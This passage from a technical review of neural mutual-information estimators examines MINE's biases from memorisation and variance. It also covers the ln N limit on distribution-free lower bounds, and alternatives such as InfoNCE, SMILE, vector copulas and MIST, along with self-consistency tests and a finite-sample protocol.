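As c grows, the estimate tends to ln n, although the true mutual information is zero. If the shuffled pairs include no true pair, the second term of the bound is ln 1 = 0, so the estimate is c.

| Score c | Estimate over all pairings, n = 1,000 | Estimate with no true pair among the shuffled ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 2 |
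| 5 | 4.86 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.86 | 10 |
| Limit | 6.91 | None |

McAllester and Stratos use this second case to show how badly the sample formula can mislead. If scores run from 0 to some maximum, the formula's highest possible value is that maximum, which occurs when every true pair has the top score and every shuffled pair has 0. (They also prove that no estimator can guarantee a lower bound much above ln n, which is a separate result.)

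Whether the estimate has a limit depends on how the code shuffles the sample. A random shuffle of the whole sample leaves no pair in place about 37% of the time, and the estimate then has no limit. If k of the n pairs stay in place, the limit is ln(n/k). Fritschek and colleagues deliberately exclude true pairs by using every mismatched pairing in batches of 64. This avoids contaminating the second mean, and it does no harm if a simulator can supply new samples at every step. On a fixed data set, it would remove the only limit on how much memorisation can raise the estimate.

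Real networks do overestimate the true value. Abdelaleem and colleagues took ten pairs of correlated variables that shared 2.77 nats in total and passed each side through its own random network to produce two 500-dimensional variables. They then trained two estimators related to MINE, called InfoNCE and SMILE. InfoNCE compares each true pair with other pairings in its batch, and SMILE limits the scores in the second term of MINE's formula. With both 256 and 16,384 sample pairs, the estimate on the training data started too low, passed the true value and kept rising. The shape of the curve did not show where the estimate became too high, so waiting for it to level off would not have given the right answer.

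### What a held-out estimate repairs

Memorising cannot raise a held-out estimate, because the critic was not trained on the pairs it scores. The critic in the example above would score every new pair 0, so its held-out estimate would be zero. That is correct for independent variables, but the estimate would also be zero if the variables were strongly dependent. Memorising makes the bound looser on new data, and a held-out estimate reflects that looseness but does not correct it.

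A real network's held-out estimate can fall below zero, since the network may give unfamiliar pairs extreme scores in the wrong direction. In the experiment with 500-dimensional data, held-out estimates rose at first and then collapsed, some to below zero. Held-out estimates were too low in every case Abdelaleem and colleagues examined. Holding out data also leaves fewer pairs to train the critic.

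Abdelaleem and colleagues show that, for samples of equal size, the held-out estimate is on average no higher than the training estimate if training finds the best critic for its sample. This is because no other critic can give a higher estimate on that sample. The result does not show that the true value lies between the two estimates. They argue that the held-out estimate is too low if the critic is perfect and the training estimate is exact, but those assumptions conflict when the sample is finite. A perfect critic's held-out estimate is slightly too high on average because of the logarithm, and the training estimate is on average at least as high. They call their proof loose and give a counter-example in which a critic with a single peak happens to match the only test pair.

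They recommend stopping training where the held-out estimate peaks and reporting the training estimate from that point. On the 500-dimensional data, this rule gave an estimate close to the true 2.77 nats with only a few hundred pairs. It relies on the critic being nearly right by then but not yet badly overfitted, which no theorem guarantees. The reported number is also a training estimate, so it isn't a lower bound.

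### Dimension, critic size, training and batches

A change to an experiment can reduce one error and increase another. The first row of this table applies when the true mutual information stays the same.

| Change | Loose bound (down) | Log of a sample mean (up) | Memorised pairs (up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dimensions | Larger | Similar for a good critic | Larger |
| Larger critic | Smaller, if there is enough data | Larger if scores become more extreme | Larger |
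| Longer training | Smaller until overfitting begins | Larger as scores spread out | Larger |
| Larger batches | Smaller, through better gradients | Smaller | Higher ceiling |

Tsur and colleagues give a version of Sreekumar and Goldfeld's error bound that shows the role of dimension. For a critic with k neurons in one hidden layer, n samples and d dimensions, the bound on the error is of order

d^(1/2) k^(−1/2) + d^(3/2) (log k)^7 n^(−1/2).

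Going from 10 dimensions to 1,000 multiplies the first term, which comes from the limits of the network, by 10 and the second, which comes from the sample, by 1,000. These are worst-case figures, and the number of recorded dimensions can be a poor guide to how difficult a particular data set is.

Abdelaleem and colleagues showed this by fixing the data at 500 dimensions and the mutual information at 2.77 nats, then varying the number of hidden variables that carried the dependence. With 10 hidden variables, InfoNCE came close to the true value with fewer samples than dimensions, as long as the critic summarised each side in at least 10 numbers. With 100, it recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 it stayed far below the true value. Because more hidden pairs shared the same total information, the correlation in each pair fell from about 0.65 to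 0.23 and then to 0.11. These runs used the early-stopping rule, so memorisation was unlikely to hide the shortfall.

Memorising is easier in high dimensions. With 256 pairs in 500 dimensions, even the simple critic aᵀWb, where W is a matrix of weights, can give every true pair the score c and every other pairing 0. This works whenever the 256 vectors on each side are linearly independent, as random continuous data almost always are. In ten dimensions, the same critic has only 100 weights and cannot do this.

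Critic size involves a similar trade-off. On spiral-shaped data, Abdelaleem and colleagues got much better estimates by widening the critic's layers from 16 units to 256. *Reducing the Variance of Variational Estimates of Mutual Information* argues against large critics using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well some critic in a family can match random plus and minus signs attached to the samples. It is high for a family that can memorise anything. In the paper's bound on the sampling error, this complexity is multiplied by 8e^(2M) when the critic's scores lie between −M and M. The multiplier is about 176,000 for M = 5, so the bound supports the claim that larger critics increase sampling error but cannot predict by how much.

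There is also no safe number of passes through the data. Sixty-four passes through 256 pairs give the network as many examples as one pass through 16,384, but the repetition gives it far more opportunity to memorise the pairs. Larger batches reduce the error from the logarithm and stabilise the gradients. They also raise the limit on memorising if the code compares all pairings within a batch. For a batch of size b, that limit is ln b, which is 4.2 nats for a batch of 64 and 6.9 for a batch of 1,024.

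### The drifting constant

Choi and Lee designed their penalty to stop the critic's free constant from drifting during training. How much the drift matters depends on how researchers compute the final estimate.

Choi and Lee argue that drift can make estimates noisier, because adding C to every score multiplies the variance of the mean of exp(g) by e^(2C). But MINE uses the logarithm of that mean, so for a single frozen critic the constant cancels on any sample. In that case, drift adds no bias or noise unless the scores grow so large that exp(g) overflows the computer's number format.

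Drift in the critic's constant causes bias if researchers pool scores from different moments in training. If half of the scores come from a critic whose constant is 0 and half from an otherwise identical critic whose constant is 2, the mean of the first term rises by 1, but the log term rises by ln[(1 + e²)/2] = 1.43, so the estimate falls by 0.43 nats. With constants of 0 and 4, it falls by 1.33. Computing a separate estimate for each batch and averaging the results avoids this bias because the constant cancels within each batch, but the error from taking logarithms of small-sample averages remains. In their theorem, Choi and Lee attribute the bias of both methods to drift, although their own algebra shows the constant canceling in the per-batch estimates. Their penalty keeps the constant nearly fixed, which makes pooling valid. Freezing the critic before scoring any pairs has the same effect.

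The penalty also kept training stable with batches of 32, where plain MINE and NWJ had both diverged. Choi and Lee then tested the regularised versions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. One task pairs each image with its label, and the other pairs two images of the same class. If the image determines the label, the true mutual information in both tasks is ln 10 for CIFAR-10 and ln 100 for CIFAR-100. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

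| Task | True value | MINE | Regularised MINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, image and label | 2.303 | 2.300 ± 0.003 | 2.298 ± 0.005 |
| CIFAR-100, image and label | 4.605 | 4.597 ± 0.011 | 4.603 ± 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, two images | 2.303 | 2.233 ± 0.674 | 2.240 ± 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100, two images | 4.605 | 4.634 ± 0.186 | 4.563 ± 0.162 |

Regularisation barely changes MINE's estimates, even though Choi and Lee chose the penalty strength that gave the best estimates. Regularisation matters far more for NWJ, which failed completely on both two-image tasks without it and reached 1.91 and 4.07 nats with it.

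The near-perfect results for images and labels overstate MINE's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the MINE critic picked the wrong label for 15% of test images. In those cases it gave the right label at most half of the probability, so with exact means its bound on test images could not exceed 2.303 − 0.15 × ln 2 = 2.20 nats. The reported 2.300 must therefore include an upward error, either from scoring the training images or from taking the logarithm in batches of only ten. The benchmark hides such errors because its true value, ln 10, is also the highest value the bound can reach over all pairings of the training images and labels. A critic that had memorised randomly assigned labels would reach the same 2.30 nats, although the true mutual information would then be zero.

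## Why do the estimates vary so much, and how large a value can a sample support?

A single MINE estimate can be off by much more than its bias, which is the error in the average estimate over many samples. The main cause is the second term of the bound, the log of the mean of exp(g) over independent pairs. With a perfect critic, exp(g) is the density ratio, and its exact mean over these pairs is 1. When two variables share a lot of information, nearly all of that mean comes from pairs too rare to appear in a typical batch.

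### Rare pairs carry the weight

Suppose A takes one of 22,026 equally likely values and B is a copy of A, so that they share ln 22,026 = 10 nats. An independently drawn pair matches with probability 1/22,026. The density ratio is 22,026 for a matching pair and 0 for any other. No batch of 64 independent pairs gives the correct estimate of 10 nats. About 99.7% of batches contain no match, so their mean ratio is 0, its logarithm is minus infinity and the estimate is infinite. (A trained critic gives mismatched pairs finite scores, so its estimate would be too high but finite.) Nearly all the other batches contain one match, which makes the mean ratio 344 and the estimate 10 − ln 344 = 4.16 nats.

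The same cause affects Gaussian data, though less starkly. For example, two Gaussian vectors can share 10 nats through twenty correlated pairs of components, with each pair independent of the others. Over true pairs of vectors, the log density ratio is distributed symmetrically around 10, so half of them have a ratio above e^10, or about 22,026. Among independently drawn pairs, fewer than 1 in 44,000 has a ratio that high, but those pairs contribute half of the mean ratio.

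The first term of the bound varies much less than the second. In the same Gaussian example, the perfect critic's scores have a variance of 12.6 over true pairs, so their mean over a batch of 64 has a variance of only 0.2. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) constructs variables for which the first term is noisy too, because some pairs carry far more information than others. Even then, its variance grows only with the square of the mutual information, while the second term's grows exponentially.

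### The exponential variance theorem

Write w = p/q for the density ratio and w̄ for its mean over n independent pairs. Song and Ermon proved that

Var(w̄) ≥ (e^I − 1) / n,

where I is the true mutual information. The proof has three steps:

1. The variance of w is E_q[w²] − 1, because w has mean 1 over independent pairs.
2. E_q[w²] equals E_p[w], because weighting independent pairs by w turns them into true pairs.
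3. E_p[w] is at least exp(E_p[ln w]) = e^I, by Jensen's inequality.

Dividing by n gives the result. NWJ subtracts the mean w̄ directly, so its variance is at least this large for every n. MINE subtracts ln w̄. The logarithm has a slope of 1 at w̄ = 1, so when n is large enough to keep w̄ near 1, ln w̄ varies about as much as w̄ does. MINE therefore has the same minimum variance, but only in the limit of large n.

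For the copied variable, the theorem gives the exact variance, because w is the same for every true pair. Gaussian variables do worse. Let u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Over true pairs, u and v are independent with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, and the density ratio splits into three factors:

w = (1 − ρ²)^(−1/2) × exp[ρu² / (2(1 + ρ))] × exp[−ρv² / (2(1 − ρ))].

The factor with u averages (1 − ρ)^(−1/2) and the factor with v averages (1 + ρ)^(−1/2), so E_p[w] = 1/(1 − ρ²). Since I = −0.5 ln(1 − ρ²), this equals e^(2I), and the variance of w̄ is exactly (e^(2I) − 1)/n. With several independent pairs of components, the ratios multiply and the mutual information values add, so the formula also holds for the total mutual information.

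The next table gives the number of independent pairs needed to reduce the variance to 0.1, a standard deviation of about 0.32 nats.

| Mutual information | Fewest pairs for any data | Pairs for Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 64 | 536 |
| 5 nats | 1,474 | 220,000 |
| 10 nats | 220,000 | 4.9 billion |

Song and Ermon also measured the variance in their twenty-dimensional Gaussian test, which used batches of 64.

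| True value (nats) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum according to the theorem | 0.10 | 0.84 | 6.3 | 47 | 344 |
| Measured, NWJ | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.36 | 16.5 | 99 |
| Measured, MINE's formula | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1.54 |

The NWJ variances grow roughly exponentially, as predicted, but every measured value is below the theorem's minimum. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a perfect critic. Batches with a very heavy pair are also so rare that an experiment may never draw one, which makes the measured variance too low. MINE's logarithm also damps the few huge values of w̄, and a batch of 64 is far too small for the large-n result to apply.

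MINE's formula has low variance at 10 nats, but that doesn't show that it is accurate. With batches of 64, even a perfect critic would overestimate by more than a nat on average, because most batches lack the rare pairs that carry the most weight. Song and Ermon measured a bias of only 0.22 nats, so their imperfect critic must have lowered the estimate almost as much as the missing pairs raised it.

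### How many pairs are enough?

A few huge but very unlikely values can dominate a variance, so the table above may exaggerate how many pairs a good estimate needs. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a better criterion. Importance sampling uses draws from one distribution to estimate an average under another, weighting each draw by the density ratio. With a perfect critic, MINE's second term is the special case that averages only the weights.

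They proved that roughly e^I draws are both necessary and sufficient when ln w varies little over true pairs. With far fewer, w̄ usually falls short of 1, which makes MINE's estimate too high. If ln w has a typical spread of s, the threshold becomes a range that extends by a factor of about e^s in each direction. For the Gaussian data at 10 nats, s is 3.6, so the threshold is 22,000 pairs, give or take a factor of about 35. By the variance formula, 485 million pairs would reduce the variance only to 1. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that settles what happens within the range.

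Chatterjee and Diaconis also showed that the variance computed from a sample is not a safe test of convergence. In their example, the two distributions count successes in 100 trials, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. The computed standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws, even where the actual error was large. They proved that a convergence criterion based on this variance will, with high probability, be met by a sample size that does not depend on the problem. MINE has the same weakness. Batches that all lack the heavy pairs can give very similar estimates, so narrow error bars across batches are weak evidence of accuracy.

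As an alternative check, they suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples. An average share below about 1% suggests that the sample is large enough. In MINE, the weights would be the values of exp(g) over shuffled pairs. The check can fail if one very rare value carries half of the total weight and all the others share the rest equally. Until that value appears, the sampled weights are all equal, so the largest share is small in a large sample even though the mean is 0.5 instead of 1.

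### The ln N limit

The problem remains if we change the formula. A distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound is at or below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distributions are. McAllester and Stratos proved that any such bound on D(p‖q), computed from N samples of q, is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, even if the researcher knows p exactly.

The proof uses a decoy distribution, which is almost the same as q but contains a trace of p:

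q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.

1. The decoy's probability is at least p/N everywhere, so p/q̃ never exceeds N and D(p‖q̃) is at most ln N.
2. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4, all N draws from the decoy come from its q part. They then look exactly like draws from q.
3. Suppose a method returned more than ln N on samples from q with probability above 4δ. On samples from the decoy it would do so with probability above δ. Those answers would be wrong, which breaks the guarantee.

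The limit is 6.9 nats with 1,000 samples and 13.8 with a million. Certifying the 16.6 nats of the earlier twenty-component Gaussian example would take about 16 million samples, and 100 nats would take about 10⁴³.

For mutual information, q must be the product of p's marginals, a condition the decoy generally doesn't meet. The ln N limit therefore applies to methods that treat the true and shuffled pairs as samples from two arbitrary distributions, as the Donsker-Varadhan formula does. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the limit for this case, where the researcher has only n samples from each distribution.

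For methods that exploit the product structure, McAllester and Stratos proved a looser limit. If a lower bound on mutual information holds with 99% probability for every distribution, then its value on N ≥ 50 pairs is at most 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 96%. For 1,000 pairs, that is 18.8 nats. Their proof uses the fact that the mutual information between two discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. If the number of equally likely values is a large enough multiple of N², then N draws will probably contain no repeats. Draws from a vastly larger set would look the same, so no method can use the sample to guarantee an entropy much above 2 ln N.

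An estimator can return a larger value than these theorems allow a researcher to guarantee. McAllester and Stratos tested MINE on 128-dimensional Gaussian data with batches of 128, for which ln N is 4.85. For true values of 4.1, 18.4 and 106.3 nats, MINE returned 2.6, 9.4 and 34.6, even though they had used the true values to choose its settings. The last estimate exceeds even 12.9 nats, which is ln N when N counts all 384,000 pairs seen in training. But it is less than a third of the true value, and they warn that MINE is highly unstable in this range. The theorems also do not limit upper bounds, and they matter little when the true mutual information is well below ln N.

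Foresti and colleagues make the stronger claim that no distribution-free estimate from N samples can exceed ln N. In their example, A is uniform between 0 and 1, and B records which of n equal intervals contains A. The mutual information is ln n, but with fewer than n samples, some intervals must remain unseen. The example shows why large values require many samples, but the claim is too strong as worded, because MINE returned values above ln N.

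### Assumptions that escape the limit

The decoy argument applies only if the lower bound must also be guaranteed to hold for the decoy. McAllester and Stratos note that bounds designed for particular distributions may exceed the limit, and *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) likewise concludes that a better lower bound requires additional assumptions.

A sample can support a much larger estimate when the form of the distribution is known. Suppose the variables are known to be Gaussian, and each component of A correlates only with its partner in B. The standard error of a correlation ρ estimated from N samples is about (1 − ρ²)/√N. A small error in ρ is multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ²) in the formula for mutual information, so the error in each component's contribution is about ρ/√N, which never exceeds 1/√N however strong the dependence. For twenty components with ρ = 0.9, 1,000 samples give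 16.6 ± 0.13 nats, although the distribution-free limit of ln N is 6.9. Rounding errors in ρ, unlike sampling errors, do not shrink as the correlation strengthens. Foresti and colleagues calculate that an error of one millionth in ρ, about the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, prevents reliable estimates beyond about 6.6 nats for a single pair of components.

Abdelaleem and colleagues rely on a weaker assumption, that a few hidden variables account for all the dependence. Their estimate was accurate with 256 pairs of 500-dimensional data, but the true value was 2.77 nats, below ln 256 (5.5), so this result does not test the ln N limit. In a harder test with a true value of 5.5 nats, a regularised estimator was accurate from roughly 100 pairs upwards, even though ln 100 is only 4.6. In their analysis of Gaussian hidden variables, the number of pairs needed scales as K²/I, where K is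 the number of hidden variables. For a given K, the dependence is therefore easier to find when the mutual information I is higher, which is the opposite of the distribution-free result.

Another possible assumption is smoothness. Foresti and colleagues analyse an estimator based on a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. If the gradients of the log densities change slowly enough, the number of samples the estimator needs grows in proportion to the dimension and more slowly than the mutual information. On Gaussian data with 64 components per variable and 128 nats of mutual information, it returned about 100 nats. When they gave each component a uniform distribution but kept the same dependence, the true value was still 128 nats, but the estimator returned only about 50. Uniform distributions have sharp edges, which violate the smoothness assumption.

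Researchers cannot use a sample to confirm the assumption that rules out the decoy, because samples from the decoy often look exactly like samples from q. If they report a value well above ln N, they therefore need another reason to believe the assumption, such as knowledge of how the data were generated.

### Lower variance costs bias

Song and Ermon point out that an imperfect critic can have a lower variance than a perfect one, but only by loosening the bound. Wunder, Groß and colleagues (2021), in *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation*, give a version of the variance theorem that makes the trade-off explicit. As before, let r be the joint distribution that a critic implies. When n is large, the variance of MINE's second term is at least about

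(e^(D(r‖q)) − 1) / n,

while the bound falls short of the true value by D(p‖r). Reducing this minimum variance means moving r towards q, so that the critic scores pairs as if they were closer to independent. When the variables are dependent, this moves r away from p and loosens the bound.

In the Gaussian example with 10 nats, each of the twenty pairs of components has a correlation of 0.795. The table shows what happens if the critic is perfect except that it assumes a weaker correlation. The last column gives the number of independent pairs at which the variance of the second term is about 0.1.

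| Correlation the critic assumes | Bound with exact means | Shortfall | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.795 (correct) | 10.0 | 0 | 4.9 billion |
| 0.7 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 7.1 million |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3,100 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 56 |

Accepting an estimate 0.7 nats lower reduces the number of pairs needed almost 700-fold, but an estimate from a few dozen pairs misses more than half of the mutual information. A critic that assumes too strong a correlation needs more pairs and captures less of the information.

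Established estimators show the same tradeoff between bias and variance. In Song and Ermon's Gaussian test at 10 nats, NWJ had a bias of 3.0 and a variance of 99. InfoNCE, which cannot return more than the log of the batch size, had a bias of 5.9 and a variance that rounded to zero. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) combines the two into an adjustable estimator that reduces bias but increases variance. A stable estimate can therefore mislead researchers who compare layers of a network. With batches of 64, InfoNCE returned about 4.0 nats when the true value was 8 and about 4.1 when it was 10, so two layers that differ by 2 nats could look almost identical.

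## Which estimators and checks improve on plain MINE?

Some replacements for MINE limit how much the noisy second term of its bound can vary, and others avoid that term. A third group simplifies the data before estimating mutual information, and one recent method pretrains a network on samples with known mutual information.

### InfoNCE and SMILE

MINE averages exp(g) once over a whole batch of shuffled pairs. InfoNCE, also known as contrastive predictive coding, computes a separate average for each true pair. For a batch of n pairs (a_i, b_i), the estimate is

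(1/n) Σ_i ln { exp g(a_i, b_i) / [(1/n) Σ_j exp g(a_i, b_j)] }.

This comes from applying the Donsker-Varadhan bound to the distribution of B given each value of A and averaging the results. Each true pair appears in its own denominator, so no ratio can exceed n and the estimate cannot exceed ln n.

The ceiling also removes most of the variance. For example, the variable with 22,026 equally likely values shares 10 nats with its copy. With a perfect critic and batches of 64, InfoNCE returns exactly ln 64, or 4.16 nats, in the roughly 91% of batches where all 64 values differ, and about 4.14 nats in nearly all the rest. The estimate barely varies between batches, but it is almost 6 nats too low.

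SMILE, which Song and Ermon introduced, keeps MINE's formula but clips the scores in its second term to lie between −τ and τ:

E_p[g] − ln E_q[exp(clip(g, −τ, τ))].

With τ = 5, clipping keeps the weight of every independent pair between 0.007 and 148. If the clipped weights average about 1, their mean over 64 pairs has a variance of at most 2.3. Without clipping, the variance of this mean is about 7.6 million for a perfect critic and Gaussian variables that share 10 nats.

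Because of the clipping, SMILE is no longer a lower bound, even with exact means. For the copied variable, a perfect critic with τ = 5 gives 14.3 nats, because clipping shrinks the rare heavy weights that should bring the second term up to zero. The clipped formula also can't be used as a training objective, since a critic that gave every pair a score of 1,000 would reach 995 nats. Song and Ermon instead train the critic to classify pairs as true or shuffled. In their tests, SMILE's variance was nearly two orders of magnitude below NWJ's at a similar bias. Lowering τ always reduced the variance, but its effect on the bias depended on the data and the critic.

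InfoNCE and SMILE are both unreliable when the true mutual information is high. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested them on 500-dimensional data with a true value of 5.55 nats, using batches of 128. InfoNCE levelled off near its ceiling of 4.85 nats, while SMILE's overestimate grew with the sample size. They fixed SMILE by having the critic summarise each input as a Gaussian distribution instead of a point, and by penalising that distribution's divergence from a standard Gaussian. To memorise pairs, a critic needs a sharp, distinctive summary for each one, which the penalty discourages. This regularised estimator, mentioned earlier, was accurate from roughly 100 pairs upwards.

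### Reducing the dimension first

*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes latent mutual information, a 2024 method that trains a network to compress each variable while losing as little mutual information as possible. The method then applies the nearest-neighbour estimator to the compressed variables. By the data processing inequality, compression can lower the true mutual information but never raise it.

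How much it lowers the value depends on what the summaries keep. Abdelaleem and colleagues object that the method compresses the two variables independently, which can discard the information they share. If background clutter causes most of the variation in an image, for instance, a summary designed to reproduce the image will mostly describe clutter. On their 500-dimensional data, where the true value was 2.77 nats, latent mutual information gave 0.45 nats from 256 pairs and 1.1 nats from 16,384.

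A separable critic compresses the data during estimation. One network summarises a in k numbers, another summarises b in k numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two summaries. Training keeps the information that helps to match true pairs. Researchers can raise k until the estimate stops rising, but that value of k is not necessarily the number of hidden variables the two sides share.

Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) show in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* that this reading gives too high a number. For four correlated pairs of Gaussian variables, the estimate levelled off at k = 5 instead of 4. The best critic for Gaussian data contains squares as well as products, and a dot product needs extra dimensions to represent the squares. The overestimate was much larger when each side had a single hidden variable whose values formed eight clusters.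 They replaced the dot product with a small network that takes both summaries as input, and with this hybrid critic the estimate levelled off at the correct k in both cases. Adding noise to the observations lowered the estimated mutual information but didn't change that k.

### Vector copulas

*Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2025) removes the second term by changing coordinates. In the simplest case, where A and B are single numbers, this means replacing each value with its rank in that variable's sample, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ranking is invertible, so the mutual information stays the same, but both variables are now uniform. Under independence, every pair of ranks has density 1, so the density ratio is the joint density of the ranks. This joint density is called a copula, and the mutual information is the average of its logarithm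 over true pairs.

For vectors, the method has three steps:

1. Train an invertible network, called a flow, to turn A into independent standard Gaussian components, and train another for B.
2. Rank each component, which makes it uniform.
3. Fit the joint density of all the ranks with a mixture of up to 32 Gaussian copulas, choosing the number by how well the mixture predicts held-out pairs.

A mixture of densities integrates to one by construction, so there is no mean of exp(g) to estimate. The result can still be wrong in either direction. If the mixture has the wrong shape, the estimate is too low by the divergence between the true and fitted densities. If a flow leaves some structure within A or B, the ranks are not uniform and the estimate is too high.

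Running MINE on the ranks instead of the original data can also help. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this matched or beat plain MINE, with the largest gains on heavy-tailed data and on pairs of variables with very different distributions.

### Training on known answers

MIST estimates mutual information with a pretrained network, so nothing has to be fitted to each new sample. Gritsai and colleagues trained the network on 625,000 synthetic data sets, each with a known mutual information, to take a whole sample as input and output an estimate. They generated the data sets by applying invertible transformations, which preserve mutual information, to 16 families of simple distributions. The samples contained 10 to 500 pairs of 2 to 32 dimensions, with true mutual information from 0 to 40 nats. Training took under four hours on one graphics processor, and each new estimate takes a single pass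 through the network.

The network learns to minimise squared error, so its ideal output is the average true value among all the training distributions that could have produced the sample. This is how MIST can return 30 nats from 500 pairs, although ln 500 is only 6.2. The training set rules out other explanations of the same sample, but one of those may be correct if real data come from a distribution unlike any in the training set.

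Gritsai and colleagues found that MIST generalized well to new distribution families and to larger samples than those in its training data, but not to new families in higher dimensions. That limits its use on neural networks, whose layers often have hundreds of units. A second version predicts quantiles, which directly give an uncertainty range. These ranges were nearly perfectly calibrated for families in the training data and less so for new ones.

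### Three self-consistency tests

Nobody knows the true mutual information for most real data, but any correct answer must obey certain rules. Song and Ermon turned three of them into tests:

- **Independence:** if A and B are independent, the estimate should be zero.
- **Data processing:** processing A or B should not raise the estimate, and appending a function of A to A, or of B to B, should leave it unchanged.
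- **Additivity:** two independent copies of the problem, treated as one, should give twice the estimate.

They ran the tests on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with A as an image and B as its top t rows. At t = 0, B is empty, so the estimate should be zero. To test data processing, they supplied the same image twice on one side, and its top t and top t − 3 rows on the other. The extra rows are redundant, so the estimate should match the one for a single image. To test additivity, they used two unrelated images. They also included a generative estimator, which uses variational autoencoders to model the joint distribution of A and B and their separate distributions, then compares the densities. Gritsai and colleagues later applied the same tests to MIST.

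| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | Passed | Failed on MNIST | Failed |
| InfoNCE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| SMILE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Generative | Failed | Failed on CIFAR-10 | Passed |
| MIST | Roughly passed | Failed | Failed |

The additivity failures matter most for comparing layers, because an analyst could conclude that two layers hold equal information when one holds twice as much. With MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE, the estimate for two images came close to double the estimate for one only when B had very few visible rows. With more rows, the ratio of the two estimates fell towards 1. InfoNCE's estimate cannot double once the estimate for one image exceeds half the log of the batch size.

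Passing all three tests would not prove an estimator accurate. One that always returned zero or half the true value would also pass. The tests are still useful because a researcher can run them on the network under study. For example, appending the next layer's activations to the current layer's should not change I(X;T), since the next layer is a function of the current one.

### A protocol for finite samples

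Abdelaleem and colleagues developed a procedure that corrects some of an existing estimator's bias, adds an error bar and sometimes withholds the estimate. The procedure works with any estimator based on the Donsker-Varadhan bound, including MINE.

1. **Choose an estimator.** Start with InfoNCE and a separable critic. If the estimate approaches the log of the batch size, enlarge the batch or switch to SMILE. If InfoNCE and SMILE disagree substantially, use SMILE with random summaries.
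2. **Stop early.** As described earlier, record the training estimate from the pass at which the held-out estimate peaks. They typically allow up to 100 passes and stop after 50 without improvement.
3. **Vary the sample size.** Split the data into γ equal parts that do not overlap, for γ from 1 to 10. Train a new critic on each part, and record the mean and spread of the estimates for each γ.
4. **Widen the critic.** Repeat with longer summaries until the estimate stops rising.
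5. **Test for a straight line.** Fit a quadratic curve to the estimates against γ, giving each part a weight of 1/γ. If the quadratic coefficient is more than a tenth of the linear one, drop the largest γ and fit again.
6. **Reject or report.** If only γ ≤ 5 remains, report that the estimate is unreliable. Otherwise, fit a straight line, extend it to γ = 0 and report the value there with its prediction interval.

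Each part contains N/γ pairs, so γ = 0 corresponds to an infinite sample. A straight line fits a bias proportional to one over the sample size, such as the bias from taking the log of a sample mean, because that bias grows in proportion to γ and disappears at γ = 0. If the estimates curve strongly with γ, this suggests that other errors are still large, in which case extrapolating to γ = 0 is unjustified.

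They added a further check after the protocol failed on GAN-DIME, an estimator that averages the critic's log density ratios directly and so needs no second term. With 256 pairs and a true value of 2.77 nats, the curve passed the test in step 5, but the fitted line gave only 0.79 ± 0.10 nats. The estimates for large γ clustered near zero, well below the line. They therefore recommend rejecting any result for which the estimates at large γ fall systematically below the line.

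The protocol had mixed results on the forty tasks in *Beyond Normal*. Its estimates usually matched or beat those of ordinary InfoNCE. For example, on 50-dimensional Gaussian data with a true value of 1.62 nats, it gave 1.60 ± 0.03, while InfoNCE gave 1.4. The protocol was much less successful at identifying bad estimates. It rejected six estimates because they ended with γ ≤ 5, although all six were within 0.04 nats of the truth. It accepted the two worst estimates, which were 0.69 ± 0.04 and 0.64 ± 0.04 nats for spiral-shaped data in three and five dimensions, where the true value was 1.02.

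The estimates were too low because the critic had only 16 units per layer. A critic that is too small for the task misses information at every sample size, so varying the sample size does not expose the problem. Step 4 might have exposed it by varying the summary length, but the critic in these tasks takes both variables together and has no summary length to vary. With 256 units per layer, the estimates rose to 0.99 ± 0.05 and 1.04 ± 0.08. Both values are accurate, but the protocol rejected the second.

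The error bars measure only scatter around the fitted line, and every point comes from the same N pairs. If those pairs are unusual, or if every critic fails to capture the same dependence, the interval can be narrow and still exclude the true mutual information.

### Recent benchmarks

Abdelaleem and colleagues compared the protocol with several newer estimators on their 500-dimensional data. MINDE, like the estimator of Foresti and colleagues, uses diffusion models. All values are converted from bits to nats, and the true mutual information is 2.77 nats.

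| Method | 256 pairs | 16,384 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with the protocol | 2.84 ± 0.14 | 2.56 ± 0.07 |
| GAN-DIME | 0.79 | 2.43 |
| Latent mutual information | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| MINDE (two versions) | Failed | 91 and 285 |

The data suit the protocol because ten hidden variables account for all the dependence. Even so, the estimate from the larger sample was less accurate, and its error bar is too narrow to include the true value.

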